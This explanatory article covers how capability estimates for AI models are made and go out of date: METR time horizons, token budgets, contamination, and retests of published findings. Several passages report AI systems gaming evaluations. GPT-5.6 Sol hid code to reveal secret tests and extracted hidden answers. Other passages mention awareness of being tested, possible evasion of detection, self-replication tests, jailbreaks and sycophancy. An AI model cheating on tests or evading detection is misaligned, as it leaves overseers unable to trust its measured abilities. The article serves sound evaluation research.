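# Outdated and indirect estimates of what AI systems can do

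## What a capability estimate says, and when direct measurement is missing

A capability estimate is a statement of how well a given AI system can do a given kind of task, together with the setup used and the date. Developers use such estimates to decide whether a new model needs stronger safeguards before release, and regulators and forecasters rely on them too. Direct measurement means running that system on those tasks. Often nobody has done this, and the estimate is based instead on older results, results from a different model, or a proxy, which is something measured in place of the ability itself, such as the computing power used in training or the score on another test.

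How much to trust a second-hand figure depends partly on what the original was based on, so this section begins with the ways people state an AI system's abilities.

### Benchmarks, time horizons and other measures

Most estimates start from a benchmark, a standardised set of tasks used to compare one model with another, or this year's models with last year's. The result is usually the percentage of tasks solved, which means little to someone who has not seen the tasks. METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, therefore reports a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. According to a summary of METR's chart in the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, could complete tasks that take a programmer about 30 seconds, while GPT-5, released in August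 2025, could complete tasks that take about three hours.

The procedure appears on METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where the group keeps its current figures. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks, and for most tasks it takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Where it has no reliable times it falls back on expert estimates or on times from its own quality checks. It then gives the tasks to an AI agent, which is a model equipped with tools and a program (a "scaffold") that runs it step by step, and records six attempts at each. Finally it fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time t. In the usual form,

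p(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b ln t))),

where a and b differ from model to model. The curve falls as tasks get longer. It crosses one half at t = exp(a/b), and that point is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is shorter, at exp((a − ln 4)/b). A time horizon is thus a point on a fitted curve, and nobody observes it directly.

One of the measure's main authors wrote in a January note from METR (2026) that many people overstate its precision and draw conclusions that the evidence does not fully support. A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the task, not how long an agent can work alone, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Nor does an agent with that horizon have an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of METR's tasks of 90 minutes to three hours,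 always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times also come from people who are new to the task, so two hours on this scale is closer to two hours of a freelancer's work than to two hours of an experienced employee's.

Human task time is also an uneven measure of AI capability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for the AI systems hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, so moving from 3 minutes to 30 is a much smaller advance than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times themselves. A systematic error as large as the ordinary spread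 between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but barely change their growth rate. It is therefore safer to compare models on the same tasks than to state their capabilities in absolute hours.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score per model that the research group Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks, has no such unit. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, likens it to a general IQ score. It is useful for ranking models and tracking progress over time, but it does not identify any particular task that a model can do.

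In an uplift study, researchers give some participants access to a model, give others none, and compare how well the two groups perform. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body of AI developers, describes a version for biological weapons in which novices simulate the core steps of an attack, with and without the model. The result depends on the participants as well as the model, so a different group could produce a different result.

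### The five parts of an estimate

All these figures depend on which version of the model the testers used, how they drew out its performance, which tasks they set, how they scored the answers, and when they ran the tests.

A product name can cover several versions of a model, and a result for one version may not hold for another. For its June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received both the final checkpoint (the model's saved state after training) and a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards.

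The second part is elicitation, which covers the prompting, tools, fine-tuning and computing budget that testers use to bring out a model's best performance. METR first tries a model on a small development set of tasks, where it chooses a scaffold and fixes failures unrelated to ability. It then runs the larger test set and afterwards checks whether the model had a large enough budget of tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. Skipping this work can make a strong model look weak. Similarly, the Frontier Model Forum says that a benchmark run on a model early in development may be uninformative until the developer has fine-tuned it.

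Estimates for the same model can change with the task set. In January 2026, METR (2026) moved to a larger suite, Time Horizon 1.1, and to new testing infrastructure. Its estimates rose by 55% for GPT-5 and 11% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, but fell by 35% and 57% for two versions of the older GPT-4.

A capability estimate depends on how the work is scored and on the statistics applied to the scores. In follow-up work, METR found that agents did substantially worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks. In March, METR (2026) reported correcting a mistake in regularization, which keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes. The correction lowered the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of earlier models by less.

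Finally, the date of the test matters more than the date of publication. An evaluation at METR typically takes at least one to two weeks, and METR publishes a time horizon only once the model is public and METR is confident in the estimate. It tested Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, in March 2026 and added the result to its public chart on May 8.

### From a score to a capability, and from a capability to a risk

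A test score records what happened in a particular set of runs. A capability is the ability to do a certain kind of task, including tasks that were not in the test. Risk also depends on who would use the capability, what else they would need, and which safeguards would hinder them. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers infer capability from scores, and risk from capability, using expert judgement and threat modelling, which means working out in detail how a harm could come about.

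AI success rates can differ widely between kinds of work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 agents succeeded on 46% of the company's own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. In a breakdown by kind of work, the rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users, so no single score would have predicted both. Judgement is even harder to infer from tests that a computer can mark. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff considered none of the designs useful. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* concludes that, because the older tasks are artificial, the time horizon provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. METR largely agrees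 with him on that question, since it warns on its own page that an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI can automate all jobs. The objection is weaker against using the measure to compare models on well-specified software work.

Capability estimates affect decisions when they are used to judge risk. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have published safety frameworks that contain capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a developer's policy, or a law, requires stronger safeguards. One example is the ability to give significant help to people with basic technical training who want to make a biological or chemical weapon. A developer that wants to release a model without those safeguards needs a rule-out claim, meaning a claim that the model cannot do something or remains below the threshold.

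A rule-out claim is hard to support because failing a test is weaker evidence of inability than passing is of ability. A model that solves a task by legitimate means can do that task, but a model may fail for reasons other than lack of ability. The testers may have picked a poor scaffold or set too small a budget, the task may be broken, or the model may have refused on safety grounds, which the Frontier Model Forum advises developers to distinguish from inability. Someone with better tools might get the same model to succeed a month later. A failed test therefore leaves only a lower bound on the model's ability, set by what it has already done.

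To infer an upper bound on a model's ability from its failures, testers have to argue that their elicitation came close to the best anyone could achieve. They can also leave a safety margin between the estimated ability and the threshold to allow for error and growth. They also need tasks that the model fails, because if it passes every task, its ability could lie anywhere beyond the hardest one.

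METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and called it a "low-risk incremental improvement" with respect to the automation of AI research and to AI systems that copy themselves and operate outside human control. The model's time horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a wide range of 75 to 350 minutes, though even the top of that range is under six hours. METR also based its judgement on an earlier finding about GPT-5 and on the absence of risk-critical changes in the model's architecture, its training incentives and the means of action available to it.

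### Why direct measurement is often missing

Some capability estimates concern models that nobody can test yet. The earlier finding about GPT-5 was partly a claim about such models, because METR judged that "further incremental development" of similar models was unlikely to pose these risks. A developer who plans safeguards before a training run also has no model to test and must rely on a forecast from the model's predecessors or planned size.

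Other models exist, but outsiders cannot access them. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic had three unreleased models whose training runs ended between July and October 2026. The public learned of them in November, from a METR report that followed 11 weeks of work inside the company. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic redacted the most important evidence in that report as proprietary, and companies still decide whether to grant such access. Some publicly released models also lack measurements, because evaluators have limited staff. On its page, METR names Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a time horizon, and warns against treating its chart as a complete record of the most capable models.

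Some tests are too dangerous to run. No responsible researcher will let novices attempt a real biological weapon to find out whether a chatbot helps them, so the Frontier Model Forum describes simulations that cover substantial segments of an attack. Other tests are too slow and expensive. Uplift studies need human experts and long timelines, whereas a developer can run an automated benchmark quickly. For models behind the frontier, developers can often make do with what the Forum calls a relative capability assessment. If the new model consistently scores lower on relevant benchmarks than a model already judged safe, they infer that it is safe too. This takes little effort and is often sensible, but it compares proxies instead of measuring the dangerous ability. The effort required also limits how precise measurements can be. METR does not report the task length at which a model succeeds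 99% of the time, because that would require many more tasks, and very short ones.

A test can also become saturated, which means the best models solve nearly everything in it and it can no longer distinguish a good model from a much better one. This has happened to tests of biological knowledge and to software tasks. In a progress report for February, METR (2026) noted that most of the tasks behind its original time horizons took people eight hours or less, and that it needed much longer ones.

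Finally, a score can be misleading even when the testers have full access and suitable tasks, because the model may cheat or behave differently under test than in use. METR observed substantial situational awareness in GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning signs in the model's reasoning that it took account of being in an evaluation. METR also warned that if future models show fewer visible faults, one explanation would be that training has made them better at escaping detection. A standard evaluation before release could not determine whether that was the reason.

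### Claude Mythos Preview: "at least 16 hours"

METR's result for Mythos Preview shows the problem with a test that is too easy. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that METR examined an early version of the model during a limited period in March 2026. It estimated that the model's 50% time horizon was at least 16 hours, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 8.5 hours to 55. Five of the suite's 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer, so the fitted curve in that range depends on those few tasks and on its assumed shape. One or two different outcomes among the five could plausibly move the point where the curve crosses 50% by many hours. METR called measurements in that range "unstable and less meaningful" than those in ranges with more tasks.

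METR regards its suite as unreliable above 16 hours. "At least" means, in effect, that METR's best estimate was at or above that point and that METR declined to give a precise number. The interval begins at 8.5 hours, so the data do not exclude a true value below 16.

A reader may infer that in the spring of 2026 Mythos Preview was near or beyond the top of what the suite could measure, on self-contained software tasks that a computer can mark. The result also gives some information about rank, since METR maintained that the suite could still distinguish a much more capable model from the best publicly known ones. But METR considered measurements in this range too weak for precise comparisons or extrapolations, so the result does not show that Mythos Preview was twice as capable as a model with an eight-hour horizon, and 16 hours cannot be treated as an ordinary data point when calculating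 a growth rate. The figure is even less useful for a rule-out claim, because it has no stated ceiling and the 55 hours at the top of the interval lie in a region with hardly any tasks.

### GPT-5.6 Sol: 11.3, 71 or over 270 hours

For GPT-5.6 Sol, the main problem was scoring. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies that the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about a task's secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested with its ReAct scaffold. The time horizon estimate depended on how METR treated these attempts.

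| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | none given |

Each rule builds in an assumption. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure gives the model no credit for a task it might have solved honestly. Counting it as a success treats finding a loophole as equivalent to doing the work. Leaving it out removed all the data for several informative long tasks, which is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. The gap between 11.3 and 270 hours comes from the choice of rule, so more runs of the same kind would not close it.

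The 11.3-hour figure is the one to compare with METR's other results because it follows the standard rule. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* places it roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February, and below Mythos. The true figure could be lower or higher. Undetected cheating would have inflated the estimate, but METR believes that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats, so different instructions might have produced more honest successes. The 270-hour figure, nearly seven working weeks, is far beyond the range the suite can measure reliably, so it is not a sound estimate of the length of project the model can handle. METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement.

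It nevertheless judged that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet the Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, a capability threshold in OpenAI's safety framework. It based this judgment on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. An evaluator with direct access to the model therefore relied on proxies and a projection. This is reasonable when each model improves a little on the last one. It is weakest when capabilities jump suddenly, which is the case that matters most for safety, because a trend based on earlier models gives no sign of a jump.

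The terms of access limit what readers can check. METR's post does not give the benchmark scores it relied on. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR says that OpenAI's review changed none of its conclusions. It also says that the public should not regard the evaluation as formal oversight.

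Both results come from the Time Horizon 1.1 suite and date from the first half of 2026. On November 20, METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America, it adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite. A figure for Mythos Preview or GPT-5.6 Sol on the new tasks would be a separate estimate with its own date, and it could differ widely from the old one even if the model had not changed.

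## The ways an estimate goes out of date

An estimate is stale when it was sound at the time but no longer describes the system, or class of systems, people apply it to. Age alone does not make it stale. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (Iacono, 2026) contrasts two statements about one experiment: that GPT-4o, queried in September 2024, scored 68%, and that large language models score 68%. The first stays true, but whether the second is true depends on which models exist when someone reads it.

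An estimate can go out of date in five ways. A provider can change a system without renaming it, users can get more out of the same system, testers can change the test, new models can surpass the estimate, and the people or defences used for comparison can change.

### The system behind a name changes

The provider of a hosted model decides which weights (the numbers a model learns in training) answer requests made under the model's name. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, put the same questions to the March 2023 and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4's accuracy at judging whether a number was prime fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, about what guessing would give on a set of 500 primes and 500 composite numbers, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. On 50 easy programming problems, the share of GPT-4's answers that ran and passed the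 tests unedited fell from 52% to 10%. Chance does not explain differences of this size. In an opinion survey, GPT-3.5 changed 27% of its answers between the two versions, but two runs of the same version differed on 2.8% of answers in March and 7.0% in June.

Many readers concluded that GPT-4 had become less able. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disagreed in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, an article about the study's first version in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology. They argued that the study showed a change in behaviour, not a loss of capability. On their account, a model acquires its abilities in a long and expensive first stage of training, which developers do not repeat, and the cheaper fine-tuning that follows changes how it responds. The study's first version had also asked only about prime numbers. When Narayanan and Kapoor added 500 composites, they found that the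 March GPT-4 almost always answered "prime" and the June one almost always "composite", so neither was working out whether a number was prime.

The later version of the study includes composites, and the gap is still there. The choice of numbers probably explains the disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor left out every composite with a factor below 30, while Chen and colleagues sampled from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000. More than half of those are even, and the March version of the model could recognise even numbers as composite.

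Even so, the evidence favours the objection. GPT-4's average answer on the prime questions shrank from 638 characters to 4 because the June version skipped the step-by-step working requested in the prompt. On the programming questions, the June version had put formatting marks around its code, which the automatic judge rejected. Once Chen and colleagues removed such extra text, the result reversed, with a success rate of 70% for the June version and 52% for the March version. The old estimate would still have been useless to a company whose software needed bare code.

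Providers can change a model without changing its name. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice under one name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. Two models can also answer requests under the same name. Iacono notes that when a request to Claude Fable 5 triggered its safeguards, Anthropic could route it to another model, Opus 4.8.

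### The same weights do more

An estimate can also go stale while the weights stay exactly as they were, because people find better ways to use them. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, tried to put a common measure on such improvements, which they sorted into tools, prompting, scaffolding, ways of choosing among several answers, and better data for fine-tuning. Their measure is the compute-equivalent gain. Take a model trained with computing power C, and suppose that an enhancement raises its performance from p to p\*. If an unenhanced model would need training compute C′ to reach p\*, then

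compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C.

Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat the much larger GPT-3 on tests of facts, arithmetic and dates. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain on those tests was equivalent to multiplying training compute by more than 20. Most of the enhancements in the survey had a gain above 5, and the fine-tuning they needed typically took less than 1% of the compute used in the original training. Asking a model to reason step by step required no fine-tuning and gave a gain above 9 on many benchmarks, though each answer took about ten times as much compute.

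These figures are rough because Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and often could calculate only a lower bound from other people's results. A gain on one benchmark may not carry over to others. Training a model to follow instructions improved its instruction-following as much as using more than 3,900 times the training compute would have, but it gave no gain on many other language tests. Toolformer's fine-tuning changed the model's weights, so only the prompting, scaffolding and answer-selection methods apply to a model whose weights stay the same. Davidson and colleagues advised keeping a safety margin below any dangerous level of capability, since a cheap improvement might arrive after release.

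The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports newer evidence from direct tests, in which Epoch AI changed only the scaffold on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark for repairing software bugs. GPT-5's score moved by up to 11 percentage points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15.

Token budgets can matter even more. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes hacking tests in which agents could use up to 50 million tokens per attempt. Older models mostly stopped improving early, so testing them on a small budget missed little. Models released since November 2025 could make use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual, and they solved about 8% of the tasks only after passing 10 million tokens. An average attempt at the full budget cost around $10, which many attackers could afford. In AISI's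 *More compute, more capability*, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increases the best models' 80% time horizon on such tasks from roughly 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation, because the longest task in the suite takes 12 hours, but the increase is clear.

The effect depends heavily on the kind of task. The AISI study *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks and compared large compute budgets with those evaluators normally allow.

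| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure is based on 12 problems and varied widely between models. In half of the attempts, the testers told the model whether each answer was correct, which a real user often cannot do. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it. Results may also differ between offensive and defensive security work. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that bigger budgets raised success on an offensive benchmark but made no meaningful improvement on a defensive one, where agents often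 kept searching after they had missed the key evidence.

A test with too small a token budget underestimates a model from the start. The estimate also goes out of date when circumstances change. For example, an estimate made with 2.5 million tokens may describe ordinary use well this year but poorly next year, if 50 million tokens become cheap enough for most users.

### The measuring instrument changes

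METR's first published time horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes. In January 2026, METR re-estimated it at 5 hours 20 minutes on the new Time Horizon 1.1 suite. The model was the same, but METR had added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, some because their descriptions were confusing and others because agents could cheat on them or the scoring was wrong. METR had also changed its testing software, but that does not account for the rise, because the new software gave 4 hours 30 minutes on the old tasks, slightly less than before.

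The larger suite narrowed the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5 from 110–1,268 minutes to 170–729. Both point estimates lie well inside both intervals, so they don't contradict each other. But the old estimate of 289 minutes is no longer a good basis for comparison with new models scored on the new suite, because any difference could come from the tests as well as the models. METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models that had older figures, partly because some were no longer publicly available, so there is no like-for-like comparison for the other 19.

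METR's March 3 correction, which lowered recent values by up to 20%, had a different cause. The regularization mistake had made every fitted curve a little too flat. Strong models succeed on most tasks in the suite, so a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length, which inflated their horizons. METR says the mistake tended to lower the horizons of weak models. By the definition above, the uncorrected figures were mistaken rather than stale, because they were already wrong when METR published them. Either way, a figure copied in February doesn't match the corrected one, and the 320 minutes for Opus 4.5 dates from before the correction.

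### New models, new people and new defences

Claims about "AI" or "current models" refer to a set of models that keeps changing. Success rates on AISI's tests of self-replication, in which a model attempts steps towards copying itself elsewhere, rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. The 5% figure is still correct for the models of 2023, but by 2025 it badly understated what AI systems could do.

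Estimates of the rate of progress can also go out of date. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the cyber time horizon was doubling every 8 months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that a later estimate was about half that, and that two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then did significantly better than the revised trend. AISI could not tell whether these results were an isolated jump or the start of faster growth. How quickly a finding goes out of date depends on its subject. Iacono expects new releases to most affect rankings and claims about what AI can or cannot do, and expects findings about trust, learning or work routines to last longer.

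Many estimates also compare a model with people. If programmers became faster, the same model would have a shorter time horizon. In an uplift study, the measured benefit of the model shrinks if the group without it can use the internet and the free tools there improve. Changes in defences can also make an estimate outdated, since a model that could break into a system may no longer be able to once the owner repairs the flaw.

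Documented cases of this kind are harder to find. METR revised its human time estimates for 26 tasks when it built the new suite. The revision shows how directly the horizons depend on them, but METR was correcting its own estimates and had not observed any change in the workers. METR had also measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

### Two years in a vault

Some estimates of what an AI model can do go out of date even if the model doesn't change. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* explains that these models are static without human intervention, so a developer who stored a model's weights and the software that runs them for two years would get back the same model, but some of the old estimates would no longer hold.

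| Estimate made before storage | When the disk comes out |
|---|---|
| Score on a fixed set of tasks, with the original scaffold, budget and scoring | Holds, apart from random variation |
| "It can do this kind of task" | Holds, if the original success was genuine |
| "It cannot do this kind of task" | Needs a new test with current tools and budgets |
| Best performance anyone can get from it | Probably too low |
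| Time horizon on the old suite | Holds, but readers cannot compare it with results on a newer suite |
| Rank among available models | Almost certainly too high |
| Help it would give to an attacker | Could have moved either way |

The last row is uncertain because several changes have opposing effects. Better scaffolds make the stored model more useful to an attacker. Repaired software makes it less useful, and so do stronger public models, since an attacker who already has one gains little from the stored one. A developer deciding whether release is safe therefore cannot rely on the weights being unchanged.

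### Why "can" lasts and "cannot" expires

Write s(e) for a model's success rate on some kind of task when people use elicitation method e, meaning a particular combination of tools, prompts and budget. Let E(t) be the set of methods that people have at date t. The best success rate they can get is then

B(t) = the largest s(e) for any e in E(t).

The argument that "can" claims stay true has three premises. First, the model's weights stay the same, so a method that worked once will work about as often again. Second, people keep the methods they have, so E(t) only gains members. Third, the original success was genuine, not the result of cheating or leaked answers. If these premises hold, B(t) can rise but cannot fall, so a model that once reached a given success rate can reach it again.

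A "cannot" claim places B(t) below some level because every method tried so far has fallen short. But the same premises that protect "can" claims allow for the next method to succeed. AISI notes that if a model's score is still rising when the test budget runs out, that score is only a lower bound. A claim that no AI system can do something has even weaker support, because B(t) must then cover every model as well as every method, and developers keep adding models.

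A report of failure stays accurate for longer if it is limited to the conditions tested. "The model failed this task with this scaffold and 2.5 million tokens" lasts as well as a report of success does. A failure also carries more weight if the model's score had stopped rising with additional tokens. On HealthBench, the scores of all six models that McFadyen and colleagues tested levelled off within the usual token budget, so a low score there is unlikely to result from too few tokens, though a different scaffold could still raise it.

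Several cases seem to break the rule for "can" claims, including the withdrawal of a model. Of the 15 models named in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026), 10 no longer answered queries on August 17, 2026. A claim that customers can do some job with a particular model stops being true once the model is withdrawn. A claim about the model's weights remains true, but outsiders can no longer check it unless they have a copy. One of the ten, gemma3:12b, is an open-weight model from Google, so anyone who kept the files can still run it.

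Added refusals are another apparent exception. Between March and June 2023, the share of 100 sensitive questions that GPT-4 answered directly fell from 21% to 5%. Chen and colleagues then put the same questions inside a well-known "jailbreak", a prompt written to get round a model's safeguards, and the June version answered 31%. The refusals had hidden much of what the model would still say. Chen and colleagues did not grade the quality of the answers, so the study cannot establish how much harmful ability remained. But a claim that a model cannot do something is especially fragile when it rests on refusals, because finding the right prompt is enough to overturn it.

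Training new weights can cause a real loss of ability. AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite, even as average scores rose. A finding that a model can do a task holds while its weights stay the same, but it doesn't guarantee that the model's successor can do the task.

### Systems that learn while deployed

All of this assumes that the weights don't change between updates. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual sequence as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Because the weights are frozen, users get the same model that evaluators tested, and a test result remains valid until the developer releases an update. In continual learning, a system's weights change as it works. The article gives the hypothetical example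 of a coding assistant that adjusts itself whenever a user accepts, rejects or corrects a suggestion. After six months, its weights differ from those of the assistant that passed the tests, even though no one has released a new version.

A system that keeps learning during use could gain dangerous knowledge from legitimate conversations with security researchers. It could also refuse less, if it learned that users who object to a refusal usually have a good reason. Both changes would make "cannot" claims expire sooner. "Can" claims could expire too, since neural networks tend to overwrite old knowledge as they learn, so a success in January would not guarantee one in July. The function s(e) would change with time, and B(t) could fall as well as rise. Repeated testing would not fully solve the problem, because the system might learn from the tests and get better at passing them.

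Memory features differ from continual learning because they leave the model's weights unchanged. A chatbot that recalls a user's name or reads a stored file is looking up text. A growing store of notes can still change what the product does, but a tester can clear the notes to recover the system that was tested. Nobody knows how to remove a harmful pattern from the weights as reliably. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative wrote in January 2026 that continual learning had not arrived at scale for frontier models and might be some way off.

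### Contaminated tests and ordinary error

A contaminated test is one whose answers the model saw in training or could look up during the test. Its result is misleading from the day it is published, whereas a stale estimate was sound at first. The Decoder gives the example of IQuest-Coder, a model with 40 billion parameters that beat much larger rivals on SWE-bench. The test environment apparently contained the project's complete version history, including later changes, and the model read the existing fixes there. Contamination can also develop over time, because the answers to a public test can enter the training data of later models, so an old score may be sound while a new one is worthless.

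Ordinary measurement error would appear even if testers repeated the work the same afternoon. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts at a task take between a third of its "true" length and three times that length. Correcting for this noise might lower the time horizons of the best models by about 30%, though METR could not rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60%. The curve fitted to a model's results adds more uncertainty. When METR changed Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the better scores on easy tasks let the curve drop more steeply. The company that hosts a model can also introduce errors, for instance by cutting answers short. In Epoch AI's tests, the open model GLM-4.6 scored around 80% on a set of science questions through some providers and below 40% through others.

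The causes can be hard to tell apart. A minority of the tasks in METR's suite are public, and when METR left them out, Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the difference came from a few optimisation problems of a type that Opus 4.6 handles well elsewhere, and METR suspects that the drop mainly reflects how much a handful of tasks can move the result. Contamination could also cause such a drop, though Anthropic said that it had not trained on the public tasks.

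A tester who still has the original weights can distinguish between the explanations with two experiments. First, the tester repeats the old test exactly. If the score changes a good deal, the original number was noisy or the setup has changed unnoticed. If the score is about the same, the tester can set new tasks of the same kind and difficulty, which the model cannot have seen. A much lower score on the new tasks suggests contamination. If the model does equally well on both sets, the old estimate was sound, and any conflict with present experience comes from a newer model, a better method or a changed comparison. Once a model has been withdrawn, only the company that holds the weights can run these experiments.

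## How quickly published findings stop holding

Researchers have studied how published findings age in two ways. Some repeat old experiments on newer models and check whether they get the same result. Others use only the papers to measure how old or weak the tested models were compared with what was available. Only a repeated experiment can show that a finding no longer holds, but it takes far more work, so the largest studies measure the models' age or rank instead.

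### Fifty findings on newer models

Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, retested 50 widely cited findings about language models, dating from late 2022 to late 2025, on 20 newer models. These models came from eight developers, were released between July 2024 and September 2026, and ranged from small open-weight models to large commercial ones. For each finding, they ran the same setup on all 20 models and fitted a trend line to show how the effect changed with the models' release dates.

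Queen and Zou report the result as a relative effect size, e. A value of 1 means the effect is as strong as in the original paper, and 0 means it has disappeared. A finding has expired if the trend line is at or below 0.2, a fifth of the original effect, on September 30, 2026. In 2023, for example, Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT to write short literature reviews and found that 55% of the works it cited did not exist. If e is a simple ratio of rates, that finding expires once the trend falls to 11%. When Queen and Zou sent the same prompts to GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, the two models rarely made up a reference.

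| Verdict | Findings | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 (44%) | Miscounting letters, missing facts in the middle of long texts, giving up a correct answer when challenged |
| Weakened | 17 (34%) | Social biases, invented names of software packages, susceptibility to jailbreaks |
| Persists | 8 (16%) | Mostly preferences and judgements |
| Strengthened | 3 (6%) | Favouring their own writing when acting as judges, praising whatever the user prefers, picking "random" numbers unevenly |

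Most of the expired findings describe plain mistakes, while most of the lasting ones concern a model's preferences. This is probably because developers can see a wrong answer and train against it, but have no answer key for a slanted judgement. There are exceptions. One expired finding was that models preferred abstracts written by AI, and the trend line now points the other way. Some reasoning failures have only weakened, such as the "reversal curse", in which a model that has learned that A is B cannot say what B is. Expiry rates differ little between research topics. Five of the nine findings about reasoning expired, as did six of the eleven about flattery and deception, and in groups this small, one or two findings either way would change the comparison.

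*New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references*, a UA.News summary of an article in Nature, reports that findings stopped holding about 16 months after publication on average. Models stopped overcomplicating easy sums about six weeks after researchers described the habit, but they kept describing Black women as resilient disproportionately often for more than three years. The average appears to cover only findings that had already stopped holding, and a finding from late 2025 could be included only if it stopped holding within a year, so the average is a poor guide to how long a new finding will last. It is safer to say that 44% of the findings had stopped holding by a date when they were between about ten months and nearly four years old.

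Queen and Zou published their results as a web page, without peer review, and their choice of findings probably made the expired share larger. Well-known failures embarrass developers, who have a reason to fix them and may even train on the published prompts. A model could then pass the old test and still fail at something similar. Striking results also attract citations, and some are striking partly by luck, so they would shrink if the original model were tested again. Findings that few people cite might last longer, but this study did not include them. Even if the 50 findings were a random sample of all findings, the true expired share could be from about 31% to 58%.

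Results can also fail when rechecked, even if no newer model is involved. In *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, the source of the previous section's list of withdrawn models, researchers mainly recheck their own work on how language models describe the structure of a prompt. They audited seven of their claims and assumptions, found that one remained strongly supported, and needed no new data to find any of the failures.

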